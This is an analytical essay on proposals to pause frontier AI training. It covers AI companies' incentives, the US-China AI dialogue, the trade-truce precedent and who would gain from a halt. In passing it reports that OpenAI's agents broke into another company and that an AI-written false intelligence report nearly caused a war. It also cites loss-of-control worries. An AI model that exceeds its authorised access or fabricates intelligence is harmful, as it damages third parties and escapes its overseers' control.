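Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes interpretations of the companies' behaviour that range from marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing to a sincere proposal that is nowhere near enough. One simple explanation is that companies support whatever burdens them least, and the table fits it fairly well. A request for tools placed no burden on them and attracted more than a thousand signatures, giving evaluators access put trade secrets at risk and was done only partially,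 and nobody has adopted a joint limit.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slower one. A slower race would tend to protect Anthropic's lead, which is a common objection to moratoria. That benefit does not show that Amodei is insincere, and Anthropic's delay, if it is real, gives up some of the lead that a joint slowdown would have preserved.

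The cost explanation also fits some other actions badly. OpenAI published training figures that help its competitors judge where it stands, and Anthropic is moving well over a hundred people away from making its models more capable. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of sacrifice, because after its agents had broken into another company, carrying on unchanged would have risked a second attack and perhaps a much harsher government response.

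The companies say they cannot safely do more alone. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this argument with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival continues, the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 40 per cent. It would then be wrong for Anthropic to stop, even though a 20 per cent risk is appalling.

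The conclusion follows from the numbers, but each company can choose its own numbers. If OpenAI's leaders also believe that they are the careful ones, both companies will race because they think it is safer, and at least one of them will be wrong. The argument also applies only to a company stopping alone. It is no reason to reject a pause that binds every serious competitor, so companies that keep going only because of their rivals should welcome one.

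AI companies have not quite paused. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and also undesirable, partly because of AI's benefits, and Altman says that pacing does not mean stopping. Competition and legal risk therefore cannot fully explain why neither supports a complete halt. They explain much better why there is no joint limit on the pace of progress. Amodei has asked Congress for a waiting period that would bind Anthropic for four to six times as long as the one it adopted alone, as one would expect from a company that fears falling behind. Asking also carries little risk for Anthropic while Congress shows no sign of passing such a requirement.

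A more specific offer would help distinguish between the two explanations. A company could promise, subject to the government's approval, to delay its next training run by six months if named rivals did the same and embedded evaluators confirmed the dates. Senator Nunn was similarly specific with President Carter in 1979, when he named the defence budget he wanted. Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every rival did comes closest to such an offer, but because it depends on every rival, any one that doesn't slow down can release Anthropic from the promise.

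## Would Washington and Beijing pause together?

If only American companies stopped training, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had promised to limit training, and there was no public sign that either had asked the other to.

### A dialogue, a hotline and a spoken understanding

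Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. The last official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, were a mismatch, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new talks opened in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would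 have to tell the other.

The White House promised another exchange by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said "we have begun that important work", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session in November.

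The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America. In its account, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called for human control of AI but did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

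Because the promise is unwritten, it is easy to reinterpret. In the same interview, Bessent applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" ones. Nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation as a whole. Even a strict version would not limit the training of AI models, since an army could keep people in charge of every attack while its country's companies built ever stronger models.

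### What each government says about slowing down

Bessent gave the clearest American answer on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, notes that this reason could disappear if China cooperated. Bessent gave another reason in November, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. This is an argument against pausing alone, since the United States could keep its lead if both countries paused at the same time.

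Trump's position has been harder to determine. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to watch it". On 20 November he told reporters that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump could reject global rules and still accept rules between two governments without contradicting himself. But "guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a limit on training.

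Chinese leaders talk about control and cooperation much more than speed. Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the United States should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But China's five-year plan urges the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

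The nearest thing to Chinese terms for a limit was a post by the state broadcaster, CCTV, before the September talks. CCTV asked the United States to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and asked for proof that any rules would bind American companies equally. It also suggested that Washington first investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits. Analysts widely read the post as a signal from the government, although it does not commit the government to anything.

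US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has gone much further than either government. In late November she wrote that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. Her post did not say how long the pause should last or set terms for China, so it was more a call for American restraint than a proposal for a mutual moratorium.

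### The one-year trade suspension

The two governments have already carried out one time-limited mutual pause. After meeting in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend many of the tariffs and export controls their countries had imposed on each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American version of the terms. The table shows the main suspensions and what happened when they expired.

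| Suspended measure | Imposed by | First expiry | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded controls on rare earths, announced in October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | Extended to 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | Extended to 27 January 2027 |
| Extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods | China | 10 November 2026 | Extended by two months |
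| Export controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies | United States | November 2026 | Extended |
| Penalties on Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | November 2026 | Extended |

Both sides appear to have kept these suspensions for the full year. Most complaints concerned promises to do something rather than promises to stop doing something. China had agreed to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years and to issue general licences for rare earths. Shortly before the first expiry, Bessent urged Beijing to carry out its commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior American official told The National that some people in the US government thought China had overpromised and underdelivered (*China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026).

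The two sides may also have understood the deal differently. The White House described China's general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls dating to 2023. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, told Voice of America (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026) that China had suspended restrictions aimed at the United States while keeping its general licensing requirements. A licensing office can slow exports without announcing anything, and such a slowdown is harder to prove than a new ban.

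China complained mainly about new American measures. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the restriction violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But eight days later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban, as Bloomberg's *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reported. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing again reserved the right to respond.

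The suspension has survived a good deal of provocation, which is encouraging. The renewal is less encouraging, because it lasts two months instead of another year. Two months may be enough for trade, where exporters soon notice a new tariff or ban. It would be much too short for a pause in AI training, because neither side would have much reason to comply when the pause was so close to ending.

Trade was also an easier subject because both sides benefited immediately from a pause. American factories got minerals and Chinese exporters paid lower tariffs, whereas under a training pause companies would give up progress in return for safety they cannot measure. And each side had something the other needed. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, and its export controls helped make Washington back down the following year. China has no similar leverage over American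 AI training unless it uses minerals for that purpose too.

### Talk about slowing down, or only about accidents?

The Center for American Progress wants the dialogue to explore a slowdown. It argues that the two governments need a shared fear of losing control of AI, not mutual trust. In its view, the Chinese Communist Party probably worries less about China's own laboratories than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model under pressure from competitors and investors. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's rule, so Beijing would have a selfish reason to want American companies to slow down.

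The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

- an emergency channel
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a commitment to publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents on loss of control and possible pacing

The governments agreed on the channel and a further exchange of views. Both now talk about human control, but they have not publicly agreed on the definition or the research, and no joint text mentions pacing.

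War on the Rocks (2026) argues for a more modest goal than a pause, because it expects the two governments to accept only confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to reach and to understand. New START has expired with nothing to replace it, cheating on AI limits would be hard to detect, and neither country knows how much military advantage it would be giving up. Both governments do, however, worry about accidents. According to the article, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran.

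Carnegie Endowment (2026) also doubts the value of matching commitments, but for a different reason. It argues that improving both countries' ability to build AI safely matters far more for now than getting them to agree to do the same things. They could share warnings and testing methods while each wrote its own rules. This would be useful, but it would not help with the problem Bessent described, in which each country keeps going because the other does.

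The pessimists have so far predicted the outcome better. But they argue from what the governments want now, which can change. Trump was reluctant about guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November. Governments can also pursue both approaches at once, as Washington and Moscow did when they agreed on their hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty in the summer of 1963. The new incident channel could be part of a pause, because it would let one side ask about a suspicious data centre before resuming its own training.

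### Who would gain from a halt?

American companies have the more advanced models, although the size of their lead is uncertain. Suppose the best Chinese models are eight months behind, a figure chosen only for illustration, and both countries otherwise advance at the same speed. The effect of a twelve-month pause then depends on which activities stop.

| Terms for twelve months | Lead on the last day | Who would probably object |
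|---|---|---|
| Both stop all frontier training | United States, by 8 months | China, which stays behind |
| Neither may go beyond today's best American model | None | The United States, which loses its lead |
| Only American companies stop | China, by up to 4 months | The United States |
| Only Chinese companies stop | United States, by 20 months | China |

The result for an American-only pause may overstate China's gain. The White House accuses Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, it would slow once Chinese companies had no better American models left to copy.

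A complete halt would suit Washington better than Beijing. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests that Beijing may see proposals for limits as a covert way to contain its rise. It compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while behind. The obvious compromise is a shared limit at today's American level. Each month of the pause would then shorten the American lead by a month, so a three-month pause would cut it from eight months to five. Negotiators could also let Chinese companies close half the gap and then stop, but Beijing would have to accept a formally lower limit.

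Chip controls make a complete halt look even worse from Beijing. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, and the new rules make it harder for them to rent better chips abroad. If these restrictions continued during a pause, American companies could keep stockpiling better chips. They would then restart with a bigger advantage in computing power than they had when the pause began, even if the gap between the models had not changed.

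A longer pause would give China more time to develop its own chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" and says it has ordered few H200s while it builds its own industry. If he is right, one year would help China little, but the ten-year pause Fithian and his colleagues proposed might help it a great deal. The United States would therefore gain more from a short pause, and China from a long one. Trump saw part of this problem when he said that if America stopped selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

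Judging by the figures, China seems to have more reason than the United States to refuse a simple one-year halt. Bessent may be right that the Chinese won't pause, but American policy is partly responsible, because Washington can change the chip rules that make a pause unattractive to Beijing. Fear of an American accident, however, gives Beijing a reason to pause. If Chinese leaders really think the most dangerous models will be American, they might accept second place for a year to stop them. They have said nothing publicly that shows how they would weigh this fear against the disadvantages of a pause.

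### Powers that neither government has offered to use

Before either government could promise a pause, it would need to be able to stop its own companies. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that AI companies in the two countries do not yet supply even the information that the incident channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September does not require such reports either. The US federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

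The US government has some power over finished models. It has used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls this a de facto licensing regime. But a rule about who may use a finished model does not obviously let officials stop a company from training one in the US. The administration would probably need a new law or the companies' consent to do that, and a joint agreement among the companies could conflict with competition law.

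The licensing rules are also secret, so Beijing cannot judge whether they bind American companies. The Center for American Progress seems too generous in thinking that Washington has mostly met China's demand for equal treatment. Its reasons are that Washington restricts American models more than Chinese ones and that several states are investigating OpenAI. But CCTV asked for published rules and outside audits, and the first state law that the think tank cites as requiring audits, in Illinois, does not impose them until January 2028.

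China's government could probably order companies to stop much faster than the US government could, but it might struggle to check that they had. Lee and Hedlin say responsibility for AI is split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning agency and others. Some of these bodies lack technical staff, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. Officials have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release, but not the training, of the most advanced models.

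China would also have to decide how to handle open-weight models, which anyone can download. A pause could stop Chinese companies from training new ones, but people elsewhere could keep refining those already published. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, and Concordia, an AI safety group, are developing a scheme that would hold back the riskiest models until someone had reviewed them. If the government made the scheme compulsory, it might limit this problem for future models.

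To pause together, both governments would have to publish matching dates and say which training runs the pause covered, including runs in third countries. They would also have to let each other check compliance, which none of their agreements so far provides for. Washington would need to say whether it would keep tightening chip controls during the pause, and Beijing whether it would accept a halt that left it behind, or what it wanted in return.

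The trade truce could supply part of that return. Each government could promise to keep its tariffs and export controls suspended for some months after the training pause ended, if neither had cheated. Both would then have something to lose by cheating in the final weeks. The AI talks already take place alongside the trade talks, so the same officials could negotiate both. But if the two were linked, a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs might end the training pause, much as unrelated disputes helped to end the WTO's pause on digital duties. The truce runs only until 10 January, and Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami.
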